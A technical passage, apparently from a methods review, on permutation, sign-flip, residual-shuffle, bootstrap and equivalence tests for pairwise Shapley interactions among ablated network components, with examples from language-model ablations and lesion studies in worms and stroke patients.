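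A stronger interaction doesn't necessarily lower the p-value either. If the bonus for having all three components rises from 3 to 1,000, the index for a and c rises from 1.5 to 500, and the index for a and b rises from −0.5 to 498, but the p-values are still 0.77 and 1. The intact network now scores 1,003, and every split puts this score in one of the two groups, so every shuffled index has a size between 498 and 503, whether positive or negative. Whether the real index counts as extreme then depends only on the other seven values.

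A large p-value from a full shuffle is therefore not evidence that two components work independently. A small p-value is more informative, because separate effects alone, without interaction or noise, give an index of zero. But the 5% error rate applies to a network in which no component matters, and it may be wrong when the components all have separate effects. With four or more components, the false positive rate can even exceed 5% if some coalitions give noisier measurements than others. This is because the index may give the noisiest coalitions the largest weights, while the shuffle spreads their noise evenly over all the weights.

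One possible remedy is to restrict the shuffle. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, a study of recordings from neurons, tests whether a classifier can read a task feature from neural activity. It shuffles that feature's labels only among trials that match on the other balanced features, for example, separately within correct and incorrect trials. This leaves the other relationships in the data intact.

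For a and c, the equivalent test shuffles values within each of two groups, the four with b ablated and the four with b intact. This preserves b's separate effect and leaves 36 arrangements, of which 26 give a result at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value falls only from 0.77 to 0.72, because the separate effects of a and c still widen the null distribution. Removing those effects as well requires a different test, such as a residual shuffle or a sign-flip test.

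### What can vary between measurements

If v is deterministic and a researcher has measured every coalition, she knows the index exactly. Measuring the three-component network again would give 1.5 for a and c every time, so there is no sampling error to test. The p-value of 0.77 shows only that many other arrangements of the same eight numbers would give an index at least as large, which is no reason to doubt the interaction.

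A test is useful when the measurements contain some randomness. Suppose independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 affects each of the eight values. The index has a standard error of √2 × 0.25, or about 0.35. An index of 1.5 is more than four standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of an interaction, while −0.5 is only 1.4 standard errors away and could easily be noise. The full shuffle doesn't separate these two cases, because it compares both indices with a spread of about 2.5 that comes mostly from real differences between coalitions.

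In studies of language models, the main source of randomness is usually the choice of prompts, because a different set would give different averages and a different index. Gong and colleagues averaged their joint and separate ablations over four random draws of prompts. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) also averages over prompts when it measures the 45 pairs among ten attention heads in GPT-2. A test across prompts can show whether an interaction is likely to recur on new prompts of the same kind.

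*Perturbation Probing* (2026) ablates pairs of important neurons in two language models on 16 prompts and calculates each pair's interaction as the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. It then correlates the total interaction on each prompt with the shortfall in the single-neuron effects on that prompt. The correlations are only 0.20 and 0.18, and the paper calls the interactions "noisy rather than coherent". With 16 prompts, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The total over all pairs also can't show whether any particular pair interacts consistently.

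Resample ablation adds randomness because the replacement value comes from a randomly chosen input. The researcher can repeat the measurement with new replacements to see how much the index varies, and average over more replacements to reduce the noise. If there are too many coalitions to measure them all, the researcher measures a random sample, which also adds noise. In some tasks, the network's performance varies from run to run. For Space Invaders, Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged 16 games for each measurement.

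Training is also random, so two networks with the same design and training data can differ if they start from different random weights. Testing whether an interaction would recur in a newly trained network requires training several networks and measuring the pair in each one, however many prompts are used. It also requires a way to match components across networks, because the third head in one network may have the same function as the seventh in another.

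Shuffling outcomes across coalitions treats the coalition values as independent, but they usually come from the same network and the same prompts, so an unusual prompt can affect many of them at once. Phipson and Smyth discuss a similar problem in genetics, where measurements of different genes from the same sample are related. They recommend shuffling samples instead of genes when there is a choice. In an ablation study, the prompts correspond to the samples and the coalitions to the genes, which is a reason to prefer tests that treat each prompt as one observation.

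### Shuffles and orderings

Many papers on Shapley interactions use the word "permutation" for an order in which the components join the coalition, as in the definition of the Shapley value, and do not run a permutation test. *Calculating the interaction index of a fuzzy measure* (2024) rewrites the pair index as an average over such orderings and estimates it from a random sample of them. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) and *Faith-Shap* (2022) describe permutation-based sampling algorithms of this kind, and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) includes one, PermutationSamplingSII, in its comparison of estimators.

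To estimate the index this way, a researcher draws a random ordering of the components. For each neighbouring pair, she measures the second difference with everything before the pair intact and everything after it ablated. Each pair's average second difference over many orderings approaches its Shapley interaction index.

The method can be slow for large networks, because an ordering of n components contains only n − 1 neighbouring pairs. With 144 attention heads, each ordering updates 143 of the 10,296 pairs, so a given pair gets a new second difference once every 72 orderings on average. By the formula in *SHAP-IQ*, each ordering requires 572 coalition values.

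More orderings bring the estimate closer to the true index. In the three-component network, each ordering that puts a next to b gives a second difference of −2 or +1 with equal probability, so after 100 such orderings the estimate has a standard error of 0.15 around the true value of −0.5. More shuffles make the p-value more precise but don't change the estimated index.

"1,000 permutations" can mean 1,000 sampled orderings or 1,000 shuffles of the labels. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* samples 1,000 orderings for each region it lesions, and the resulting Shapley values have a correlation of 1 with those from a run with 10,000. This is good evidence that the estimates are stable, but it isn't a significance test. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* runs a permutation test by shuffling labels 1,000 times and adding the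 real result to get a null distribution of 1,001 values.

Even a paper about significance tests can use "permutation" to mean an ordering. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) gives a "permutation formulation" of its test that a variable has no importance. This formulation rewrites the Shapley value in the test statistic as an average over orderings and doesn't shuffle the data. Readers can tell which kind of permutation a paper used by checking whether each one required evaluating the model on different coalitions or only rearranged the existing data.

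### The closest published tests

Fakhar and Hilgetag came closest to testing this index on network components. They estimated the interaction between every pair of their network's 51 connections, using 100 orderings per element. They tested the Shapley values of single neurons and connections with a bootstrap, which doesn't shuffle anything between coalitions. They shifted each element's sampled contributions to have a mean of zero, resampled them with replacement 10,000 times, and checked whether the original mean was unusually far from zero.

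They did not apply the bootstrap to the pairs. Instead, they set aside every interaction within two standard deviations of the average, a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and looked for unusual lesion effects among the rest. This threshold identifies pairs that stand out from other pairs, not necessarily pairs whose index differs from zero. If all 1,275 indices were normally distributed noise, about 58 would still pass. If many pairs really interacted, the standard deviation would be larger and some real interactions would fail.

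Other researchers use permutation tests to study individual layers of a neural network rather than interactions. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, shuffle attention weights among positions in the text to choose the layers in which attention to an added instruction is unusually high.

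Mandel and Barnett (2024), in *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, test a network's inputs. To test whether an input matters at all, they shuffle its values among the observations, retrain the network, and compare how strongly the output responds to that input. To test whether its effect is nonlinear, they first fit a simpler model in which that input has a linear effect and the other inputs have smooth, additive effects. They then shuffle the simpler model's residuals, add them back to its predictions, and retrain the network on the result. In their simulations, this second test gave false positives at the intended rate of 5%. They calculate p as count / B rather than (count + 1) / (B + 1), but with the 500 shuffles in those simulations, this should raise the false-positive rate only to about 5.2%.

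Their test for nonlinearity avoids the main weakness of the full shuffle, because it keeps the effects that the null hypothesis allows and shuffles only the remainder. For a pair of components, those effects are the components' separate contributions.

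## Tests that allow for each component's separate effect

A useful null hypothesis for a pair of components is that their interaction index is zero on average over all prompts of the kind under study, whatever the size of each component's separate effect. The full shuffle can't test this hypothesis because it assumes that every difference between coalitions is due to chance, which is why a and c got a p-value of 0.77.

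The null hypothesis that the index averages zero across prompts is weak, because the index may still be positive on some prompts and negative on others. A stronger null hypothesis is that the pair doesn't interact on any prompt, so the measured index differs from zero only because of noise. With few prompts, a test can be reliable for the stronger hypothesis but unreliable for the weaker one.

### Why exact tests are hard to obtain

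Statisticians have long dealt with this problem in factorial experiments, which vary several factors at once and record the outcome of every combination. Measuring all eight coalitions of the three-component network is a factorial experiment with three factors, each with two levels, intact and ablated. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, sets out the definitions of the statistician Frank Yates. He defined the interaction between two factors as half the second difference, so the interaction is zero exactly when the second difference is zero.

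A permutation test is exact if its false-positive rate equals the chosen level, such as 5%, at any sample size. Under the rule in *Permutation Tests for Multi-Factorial Analysis of Variance* (Anderson and ter Braak, 2003), an exact test holds constant every effect that is not under test by shuffling only among observations with the same levels of the other factors. A test of the interaction of a and c has to hold both separate effects constant, so it can shuffle only among measurements with the same state of a and the same state of c. These measurements all belong to the same cell of the two-by-two table, so no useful shuffles remain, because swapping them changes neither the cell's average nor the interaction.

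Anderson and ter Braak conclude that no general exact permutation test of an interaction exists for the F-ratio. This statistic, the usual one in factorial experiments, divides the variation due to an effect by the remaining noise. They report that statisticians disagreed about what to do instead. Edgington held that permutations can't validly test an interaction at all, while Manly shuffled the raw data and ter Braak shuffled residuals.

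In an ablation study, the researcher can often avoid the difficulty by running the same prompt through every coalition. The separate effects then cancel within each prompt, before any shuffling.

### The sign-flip test

Suppose a researcher measures all the coalitions on each of eight prompts and calculates a pair's interaction index for each prompt. The values are 0.6, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, −0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.44. If the pair doesn't interact, noise was as likely to produce −0.6 as 0.6 on the first prompt, and the same holds for the other prompts. The researcher therefore calculates the mean for every possible combination of signs.

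Eight values have 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns. The observed values add up to 3.5, and their absolute values add up to 3.7. Making a positive value negative lowers the sum by twice its size, so a pattern reaches 3.5 only if the absolute values of its negative entries total 0.1 or less. Only the observed pattern and the all-positive pattern meet this condition. Reversing every sign in these two patterns gives two more that are equally extreme in the other direction, so the p-value is 4/256, or about 0.016.

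*Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion* (2025) traces the test to Ronald Fisher's 1935 book and says that it requires the observations to be independent and, under the null hypothesis, symmetric about their mean. They don't need to be normally distributed or have equal variances, so the test is still valid if some prompts give much noisier indices than others.

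Reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result, so with F values the p-value can't fall below 2/2ᶠ, as *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) notes for its own sign-flip test. The minimum is 0.008 with eight values, 0.03 with six, and 0.06 with five (for example, one from each of five training runs). With many prompts, researchers draw sign patterns at random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 draws, which allows p-values down to about 0.0001. When few distinct rearrangements exist, that paper treats a permutation test only as corroboration and relies mainly on whether the effect exceeds a size fixed in advance.

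The symmetry assumption holds under the stronger null hypothesis, that the pair doesn't interact on any prompt, if noise affects all four coalitions in each second difference alike. The pair's index then contains only noise. Each second difference adds the noise of two coalitions and subtracts the noise of the other two, so its distribution is symmetric about zero.

Under the weaker hypothesis, the assumption can fail badly. Suppose the index is 0.1 on nine tenths of all prompts and −0.9 on the rest, so its average is zero. In a sample of eight prompts, there is a 43% chance that all eight values are 0.1, and the sign-flip test then gives a p-value of 0.008 even though the true average is zero. The false-positive rate approaches the intended level as the sample grows, even for very skewed values, as *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019)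 proves. In this example, it falls to about 7% with 100 prompts. A researcher with only a few prompts should check the individual indices for skew before drawing conclusions about their average.

### Prompts that share a template

Many prompt sets consist of a few sentence templates filled with different names or objects. If an interaction depends on the wording, its index will tend to have the same sign on prompts from one template, so eight such prompts provide less evidence than eight independent ones.

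Suppose there are four templates with two prompts each, and both prompts in a template always have the same index. Even if the template indices are independent and symmetric about zero, all four have the same sign one time in eight. The test then counts eight matching signs and gives a p-value of 0.008, so it produces false positives at least 12.5% of the time.

*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* states the requirement more precisely. Reversing any combination of the values' signs must leave their joint distribution unchanged, but the values don't have to be independent. The test remains valid if long prompts merely have indices of larger magnitude than short ones, but not if the sign on one prompt helps to predict the sign on another.

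*Permutation inference for the general linear model* handles dependent observations by grouping them into "exchangeability blocks", which restrict the permitted shuffles. Here each template can be a block, with all its signs flipped together. If each consecutive pair of the eight prompts above shared a template, the four template totals would be 1.0, 1.1, 0.4 and 1.0. All four are positive, which is the most extreme result possible, but with only 16 sign patterns the p-value rises from 0.016 to 2/16, or 0.125. Adding a hundred prompts to each template would make the totals more precise but wouldn't add sign patterns. To reach 0.05, the researcher needs at least six templates.

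Anderson and ter Braak found the same trade-off in nested experiments, where each group contains several related observations. They insist on shuffling whole groups when comparing groups. In their simulations with extremely skewed noise, methods that shuffled individual residuals instead had false-positive rates of up to 10%.

### The residual shuffle

If a researcher has only one score for each coalition, such as an overall accuracy, she can't calculate the separate indices that the sign-flip test needs. She can instead estimate each component's separate effect, subtract these effects from the scores and shuffle the residuals.

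In the three-component network, the least-squares additive fit predicts a score of −0.25 when no component is intact and adds 1.75 for each intact component. The fit gives a, b and c equal effects because each raises the average score by the same amount.

| Intact components | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured v | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
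| Additive fit | −0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5 |
| Residual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

The additive fit contains no interactions, so the residuals have the same interaction indices as the original scores. For a and c, the index is still half the difference between two sums of four values, but the sums are now 1.5 and −1.5. There are still 70 ways to split the eight values into two groups of four. Sixteen of them give an index at least 1.5 away from zero, so the p-value is 16/70, or 0.23, down from 0.77 with the full shuffle. For a and b, it falls from 1 to 52/70, or 0.74.

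The p-values fall because the separate effects no longer widen the null distribution. The standard deviation of the shuffled indices is 1.0, compared with 2.5 in the full shuffle. If c contributed 10 points on its own instead of 1, the additive fit would absorb the extra 9 points, so the residuals would stay the same and the p-value for a and c would remain 0.23. In the full shuffle, the same change raised the p-value to 0.91.

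Statisticians usually credit this approach to Freedman and Lane, who published it in 1983. According to *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect* (2020), they didn't intend it as a formal test, only as "an alternative interpretation of a reported significance level". Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a reduced model, which contains the separate effects but not the interaction under test.
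2. Shuffle its residuals and add them back to the fitted values.
3. Fit the full model, including the interaction, to the new data.
4. Compare the real test statistic with the statistics from many such shuffles.

Ter Braak's version shuffles the residuals of the full model instead. The artificial data then still contain the estimated interaction, so the researcher subtracts that estimate from each estimate computed on the artificial data before making the comparison. In the example, the p-value for the interaction between a and c is 10/70, or 0.14. It is lower than 0.23 because removing that interaction makes the residuals smaller.

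### Why the residual shuffle is approximate

Anderson and Robinson (2001), in *Permutation Tests for Linear Models*, explain that the shuffle would be exact if the researcher knew the true separate effects. She could subtract them to recover the noise, which is exchangeable if its distribution is the same for every coalition. In practice she subtracts estimates, which leaves residuals that differ from the noise. In the table above, the four residuals with component a intact add up to zero, as do those with b intact and those with c intact, which would rarely happen with real noise.

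Shuffling breaks this balance, so part of the residual variation again looks like separate effects. This leaves less variation for the interactions, which makes the shuffled indices too close to zero and the p-values too small. With three components and only noise beyond the separate effects, the standard deviation of the shuffled indices is about 24% too low. With eight components and 256 coalitions, it is under 2% too low.

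Anderson and Robinson's remedy is to use a pivotal statistic, whose distribution under the null hypothesis doesn't depend on unknown quantities such as the size of the separate effects or the noise. A t-statistic or F-ratio is approximately pivotal because it compares the estimated effect with the noise remaining after a new fit, but the interaction index isn't pivotal. In Anderson and Robinson's simulations with 12 observations and five regressors, shuffling the residuals gave false positives 13.1% of the time with the raw coefficient and 4.7% with the t-statistic. With ten regressors, the rates were 61% and 5.2%.

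The p-value of 16/70 is probably too low because it comes from the raw index. Anderson and Robinson's formulas show that using a pivotal statistic with Freedman and Lane's method can raise this p-value but can't lower it, so the result for a and c is not significant with either statistic.

The choice of statistic also matters when a researcher shuffles the raw data. When Anderson and Robinson did this with 12 observations and two regressors, the raw coefficient gave false positives only 1.2% of the time, because the other effects widened the null distribution, compared with 5.4% for the t-statistic. Anderson and ter Braak used an F-ratio to test interactions, shuffling either raw data or residuals. Both methods had acceptable false-positive rates, but shuffling residuals detected more real interactions when the noise was very skewed. The full shuffle's large p-values are therefore partly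 due to its use of the raw index.

If the noise is normally distributed, the ordinary F-test is exact and doesn't require shuffling. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives two reasons for using Freedman and Lane's method anyway. The method may be more reliable when the noise isn't normal, and it works with powerful corrections for testing several outcomes at once.

### Why eight values give little power

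The example contains no measurement noise, so its residuals consist entirely of interactions. The interaction between a and c, the interaction between b and c, and the three-way interaction each account for 32% of the residual sum of squares, and the interaction between a and b accounts for the remaining 4%. When a and c are tested, the residual shuffle treats the other three interactions as noise, and the interaction between a and c isn't unusually large compared with them.

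As in the full shuffle, a larger bonus doesn't lower the p-value. With a bonus of 1,000 points, the residuals grow along with the index, and the p-value for a and c is still 16/70.

Mandel and Barnett, whose test of a network's inputs also shuffles residuals, recommend adding known interactions to the reduced model, as long as they don't involve the input under test. In the three-component network, every other interaction involves a or c. If the researcher adds them all anyway, the model fits everything in the eight scores except the interaction between a and c, leaving four residuals of 0.375 and four of −0.375. The real arrangement is then as extreme as possible, with a p-value of 2/70, or 0.03. Any nonzero index, however small, would give the same p-value, so it isn't evidence of an interaction.

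*Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) describes newer methods intended to give exact tests when the separate effects are unknown. One of them, the cyclic permutation test, compares the real statistic with no more alternatives than there are observations, so with eight observations its p-value can't fall below 1/9, or about 0.11.

The residual shuffle is more useful with more components, because the number of coalitions grows much faster than the number of separate effects. With eight components, the additive fit estimates nine numbers from 256 scores. But the other interactions still count as noise and can hide the one being tested. If the researcher has scores for individual prompts, the sign-flip test is usually better because it doesn't need an additive model.

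### Shuffles within one context

A researcher could also restrict the shuffle to the four outcomes in one context: neither component of the pair intact, only the first, only the second, and both. This removes the effects of all the other components, which are the same in all four outcomes, but not the separate effects of the two components in the pair.

Suppose component i adds x points and component j adds y, with no interaction. The four scores are then 0, x, y and x + y above the baseline, and the real second difference is zero. The only other values that rearranging the scores can produce are ±2x and ±2y. Most of the null distribution therefore comes from the components' separate effects, counted as interaction.

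For a and c with b intact, the four scores are 2, 2, 3 and 6, and the second difference is 3. The six possible splits give second differences of 3, −3, 5 or −5. None is closer to zero than the observed one, so the p-value is 1. No set of four scores could give a p-value below 2/6, or 0.33.

With several measurements of each outcome, the researcher can shuffle in a way that makes the separate effects cancel. Hahn, Konietschke and Salmaso (2013), in *A comparison of efficient permutation tests for unbalanced ANOVA*, describe synchronized permutations. The researcher swaps measurements between "i intact" and "i ablated" among the runs with j intact, and swaps the same number among the runs with j ablated. Suppose i adds 5 points whether or not j is intact, and there are three measurements of each outcome. Swapping one pair of measurements in each group of runs lowers i's apparent effect from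 5 to about 1.7 in both, so the second difference stays at zero. Swapping one pair only among the runs with j ablated would create a false second difference of about 3.3.

Good, in *Analysis of MultiFactor Experimental Designs*, reports that synchronized permutations are exact, unlike shuffles of all the labels. Synchronized permutations require exchangeable noise, and therefore the same variance in all four outcomes, but heavily ablated networks may well be noisier. In simulations by Hahn and colleagues, unequal variances made little difference when the groups were the same size and the noise was symmetric. When the smallest groups were the noisiest, the false-positive rate reached 8%. Researchers can easily keep the groups equal in an ablation study because they choose how many prompts to run for each outcome.

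If a researcher uses the same prompts for all four outcomes, she can swap the intact and ablated scores of i for one prompt, both with j intact and with j ablated. This only reverses the sign of that prompt's second difference. A sign-flip test on second differences is therefore a synchronized shuffle done prompt by prompt.

### Estimating the size of an interaction

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible sizes for an interaction, which a p-value does not. To calculate a bootstrap interval for the eight indices in the sign-flip example, a researcher draws eight values from them at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and records the mean. She repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the means. The resulting interval is roughly 0.23 to 0.64.

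The bootstrap doesn't require symmetry about zero, but the sample must represent the full range of prompts. In the skewed example above, a sample of eight indices all equal to 0.1 would give an interval of zero width. If prompts share templates, the researcher should resample whole templates.

Bootstrap intervals from small samples also tend to be too narrow. The t-interval, which allows for the small sample but assumes normality, runs from 0.18 to 0.70. The matching t-test gives a p-value of 0.005, compared with 0.016 for the sign-flip test. In Good's simulations of experiments with several factors, standard methods that assume normality generally did better than permutation tests, even when the data weren't normal, so the t-test is a reasonable check on the sign-flip result.

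*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a stricter rule for claiming that a model has improved slightly. The sign-flip p-value must be below 0.05, and a bootstrap interval corrected for bias and skewness must lie entirely above zero. The same rule could apply to claims of synergy. It would reduce false claims but miss more real interactions, especially with few prompts.

### Showing that an interaction is negligible

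A large p-value doesn't show that an interaction is absent or small. Both pairs in this table have a mean index of about 0.01 and a sign-flip p-value of 1.

| | Index on each of eight prompts | 90% t-interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.10, −0.05, 0.05, −0.10, 0.15, 0, −0.15, 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.07 |
| Second pair | 1.1, −0.9, 0.8, −1.2, 0.6, −0.7, 1.0, −0.6 | −0.62 to 0.65 |

The data rule out all but a very small average interaction for the first pair, while the average for the second could plausibly be as large as 0.6 in either direction.

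An equivalence test makes this distinction by taking as its null hypothesis that the average index is large enough to matter, whether positive or negative. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses a margin within which an interaction would be too small to matter, such as 0.2 points. A common method is to reject the null hypothesis if the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, as it does for the first pair but not for the second. The interval covers 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

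She can also do this by flipping signs. Subtracting 0.2 from every index of the first pair makes all eight values negative, and only one of the 256 sign patterns gives a sum that low. The one-sided p-value is 1/256, or about 0.004, which is evidence that the average is below 0.2. Adding 0.2 instead makes all eight values positive, and the same p-value is then evidence that the average is above −0.2. This version assumes the indices are symmetric about their mean.

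A narrower margin makes the claim that the index is negligible stronger. A margin of 0.2 would be wide for components whose separate effects are about 0.3, but narrow for components that each contribute 5 points. A pair can have a negligible index without being separable, so to claim that a pair is close to separable, the researcher would have to test the second difference in every context.

The table compares the methods, with "significant result" meaning a small p-value where the method produces one.

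| Method | What the researcher shuffles | Null hypothesis | Main assumptions | What a significant result permits her to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | Scores among all coalitions | No component has any effect | Scores are exchangeable under the null | Some component has an effect, alone or jointly |
| Shuffle within one context | The pair's four outcomes | Neither component has any effect in that context | The four outcomes are exchangeable under the null | At least one of the two has an effect there |
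| Synchronized shuffle | Equal numbers of measurements in both halves | No interaction in that context | Exchangeable noise, equal groups | The pair interacts in that context |
| Residual shuffle | Residuals of the additive fit | The pair's interaction is zero | Exchangeable residuals, many more coalitions than fitted effects, a pivotal statistic | The pair probably interacts, since the test is approximate |
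| Sign-flip test | Signs of the indices, one per prompt or template | The average index is zero | Independent prompts or templates, symmetry about zero | The average index on such prompts is not zero |
| Bootstrap interval | Nothing (she redraws prompts with replacement) | None | A representative sample that isn't too small | The average index probably lies in the interval |
| Equivalence test | Signs, after shifting the indices by the margin | The average index is at or beyond the margin | Independent prompts, symmetry about the mean, a margin chosen in advance | The average index is smaller than the margin |

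## Neuron pairs in lesion studies

Biologists encountered backup mechanisms long before researchers ablated language models. When they delete a gene or destroy a neuron, the organism often behaves much as it did before because something else takes over. A second lesion can also counteract the first. In cats, damage to the visual cortex impairs vision, but later damage to the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, can partly restore it.

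Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis for such cases. They tried it on a model of the neurons that control swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and on experiments that switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them. Keinan, Kaufman, Sachs and colleagues (2004), in *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis*, used it to study how cats direct their attention in space. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, extended it to yeast genes and worm neurons.

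The method treats a lesion experiment as a cooperative game. The players are neurons, genes or brain regions, and v is the organism's performance after the lesions. A destroyed neuron sends no signal, so the nearest equivalent in an artificial network is zero ablation. However, a living brain may adapt after the damage, while the weights of an ablated network usually stay fixed.

### The merged-element definition

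To measure the interaction of elements i and j, Kaufman and colleagues use the merged-player calculation that gave −0.5 for a and b in the three-component network:

I(i, j) = φ(ij) − φ(i without j) − φ(j without i)

Here φ(ij) is the Shapley value of the merged element, and the other two terms are the Shapley values of i without j and of j without i. A short proof shows that the result always equals the Shapley interaction index.

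Each of the three games has n − 1 players, namely the n − 2 other elements and either the merged pair, i alone or j alone. In a random ordering of n − 1 players, the probability that a given player finds exactly S in place when it arrives is s! (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!. This is also the weight w(S) in the interaction index. Therefore

- φ(ij) = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S))
- φ(i without j) = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))
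- φ(j without i) = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

where each sum runs over the contexts S that contain neither i nor j. Subtracting the last two lines from the first leaves the second difference Δ(S) for each S, so the result is Σ w(S) × Δ(S), the interaction index.

Kaufman and colleagues describe the Shapley interaction index as "a more general measure" than theirs. The two measures are identical for two elements, and the index is more general only because it also covers larger groups.

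The proof is useful when a researcher estimates the three values from random orderings. If she uses the same orderings for all three, the estimated interaction of a separable pair is exactly zero, provided that v contains no noise. If she draws new orderings for each value, chance differences between the samples can make a separable pair appear to interact.

### Chemical-sensing neurons in a worm

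The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* finds food by moving towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals. The neurons that detect these chemicals come in left-right pairs. In a study published in 1991, Bargmann and Horvitz destroyed combinations of these neurons with a laser. They always removed both members of a pair or neither, so each pair counts as one component. They then placed the worms on a plate with an attractant on one side and a control spot on the other. The score was the number of arrivals at the attractant minus the number at the control spot.

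Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed these data for eight components and four attractants. ASE had the highest Shapley value for every attractant. ASH had a negative value, so the worms found the attractant more successfully, on average, when ASH was missing. This fits later experiments in which ASH helped worms avoid toxic chemicals.

ASE and ASH had a negative interaction for three of the attractants: serotonin, biotin and cAMP. On average, each contributed less when the other was intact than when it was ablated. The reduction was the same for both because the index is symmetric.

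Suppose, for example, that ASH halves whatever attraction the other neurons produce, and that ASE alone produces a score of 10. ASE adds 10 points without ASH and 5 with it. ASH lowers the score by 5 when ASE is intact and has no effect when ASE is missing, because there is no attraction to halve. The second difference is −5 whichever neuron we consider first. The index is negative here because the two neurons oppose each other, but it is also negative for duplicates.

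Kaufman and colleagues conclude that ASE and ASH suppress each other, and they predict that ASE will counteract avoidance. The data support these claims less well than the wording suggests. Both directions of suppression come from the same second differences, so the symmetry is a property of the formula and adds no evidence. The scores measure only attraction, so testing the prediction would require a new game in which v measures how well the worm avoids a toxin.

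They report the sign of the interaction without a standard error or p-value. Negative signs for three of the four attractants are weak evidence by themselves, because if each sign were a coin toss, at least three would be negative 31% of the time. Even if all four were negative, a two-sided sign-flip test could not give a p-value below 0.125. The attractants are also not independent tests, since Kaufman and colleagues found that responses to cAMP and biotin depend on the eight components in very similar ways.

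### Values predicted for unmeasured coalitions

Eight components have 256 coalitions, but the worm data covered only 31. Kaufman and colleagues estimated scores for the other 225 with projection pursuit regression, which adds several smooth curves, each applied to a different weighted sum of the inputs. To check the predictions, they left out each measured coalition in turn and predicted its score from the rest. The predictions explained between 65% and 80% of the variance, depending on the attractant.

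At least 57 of the 64 second differences behind the index for ASE and ASH include a predicted score. The pair has one second difference for each context, and each requires four scores that no other context of that pair uses. The 31 measured scores are therefore enough for at most seven second differences.

Kaufman and colleagues argue that Shapley values are more accurate than the individual predictions, because the errors of an unbiased predictor tend to cancel in the average. This is true, but averaging reduces the error less for a pair's index than for a single component's Shapley value. If the errors in all 256 scores are independent with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is 0.28σ for the Shapley value of one component and 0.45σ for the index of a pair.

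For the worm, unexplained variance of 20% to 35% means σ is between 0.45 and 0.59 times the standard deviation of the scores. The standard error of the index is then 0.20 to 0.27 times that standard deviation. Even under these favourable assumptions, an index would have to be about half a standard deviation from zero before we could rule out prediction error as the explanation.

Prediction errors average out poorly in the index because its weights are uneven. Of the 64 contexts, the one with none of the other six components intact and the one with all six intact each carry a seventh of the weight, and together they produce about 80% of the error variance. An experimenter who can choose which components to lesion should therefore measure the eight coalitions in these two contexts instead of predicting them. Doing this for all 28 pairs among eight components takes 74 measurements.

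Systematic errors are more dangerous because they don't cancel. In the three-component network, the additive fit accounts for 84% of the variance in the eight scores, but its fitted values would give every pair an index of zero, while the real indices are −0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The worm predictions passed a stricter check, in which each score was predicted from data that excluded it, but this check also tested scores rather than interactions. A more relevant check would compare predicted and measured second differences in contexts where all four scores are available.

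The choice of predictor can substantially change the Shapley values estimated from stroke patients. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, estimated the contributions of eight brain regions in each hemisphere from 148 patients, but reported no pair indices. They trained a predictor either on the percentage of each region that the stroke had damaged or on a label, intact or lesioned. For the left hemisphere, the typical prediction error was 5.6 points on the stroke scale with both kinds of data. But the rank correlation between the two sets of Shapley values was −0.21 for the left hemisphere and −0.05 for the right. Eight regions are too few for a precise correlation, but both figures should be close to 1 if the choice made little difference.

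By comparison, sampling 100 orderings instead of using all 256 coalitions hardly changed the results, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.95. Most of the uncertainty in such a study comes from the predicted scores.

Zavaglia and colleagues based their error bars on leaving out one patient at a time. For the left hemisphere, this gave 77 sets of contributions that could hardly differ, because they came from almost identical data. The standard jackknife formula would multiply their standard deviation by about 8.7 to get a standard error. Zavaglia and colleagues report that every contribution except one differed significantly from zero, which is hard to accept if the tests used the standard deviation without this correction.

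Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, handled this better. They also measured only single contributions, for 150 brain regions and tracts in 272 patients, but they repeated the analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples of patients. Their standard errors therefore account for chance in which patients were sampled, but not for systematic error in the predictor.

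Both stroke studies shuffled the clinical scores among patients at random and counted how often the shuffled scores matched the real ones, but they did this to test the predictor, not the contributions. In Toba and colleagues' data, the shuffled scores were 80% accurate, compared with 95% for the predictor. However, only 30 of the 272 patients had the movement deficit under study, so a rule that called every patient normal would have been 89% accurate. The predictor was only 6 percentage points more accurate than this stronger baseline.

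### Joint effects of yeast genes

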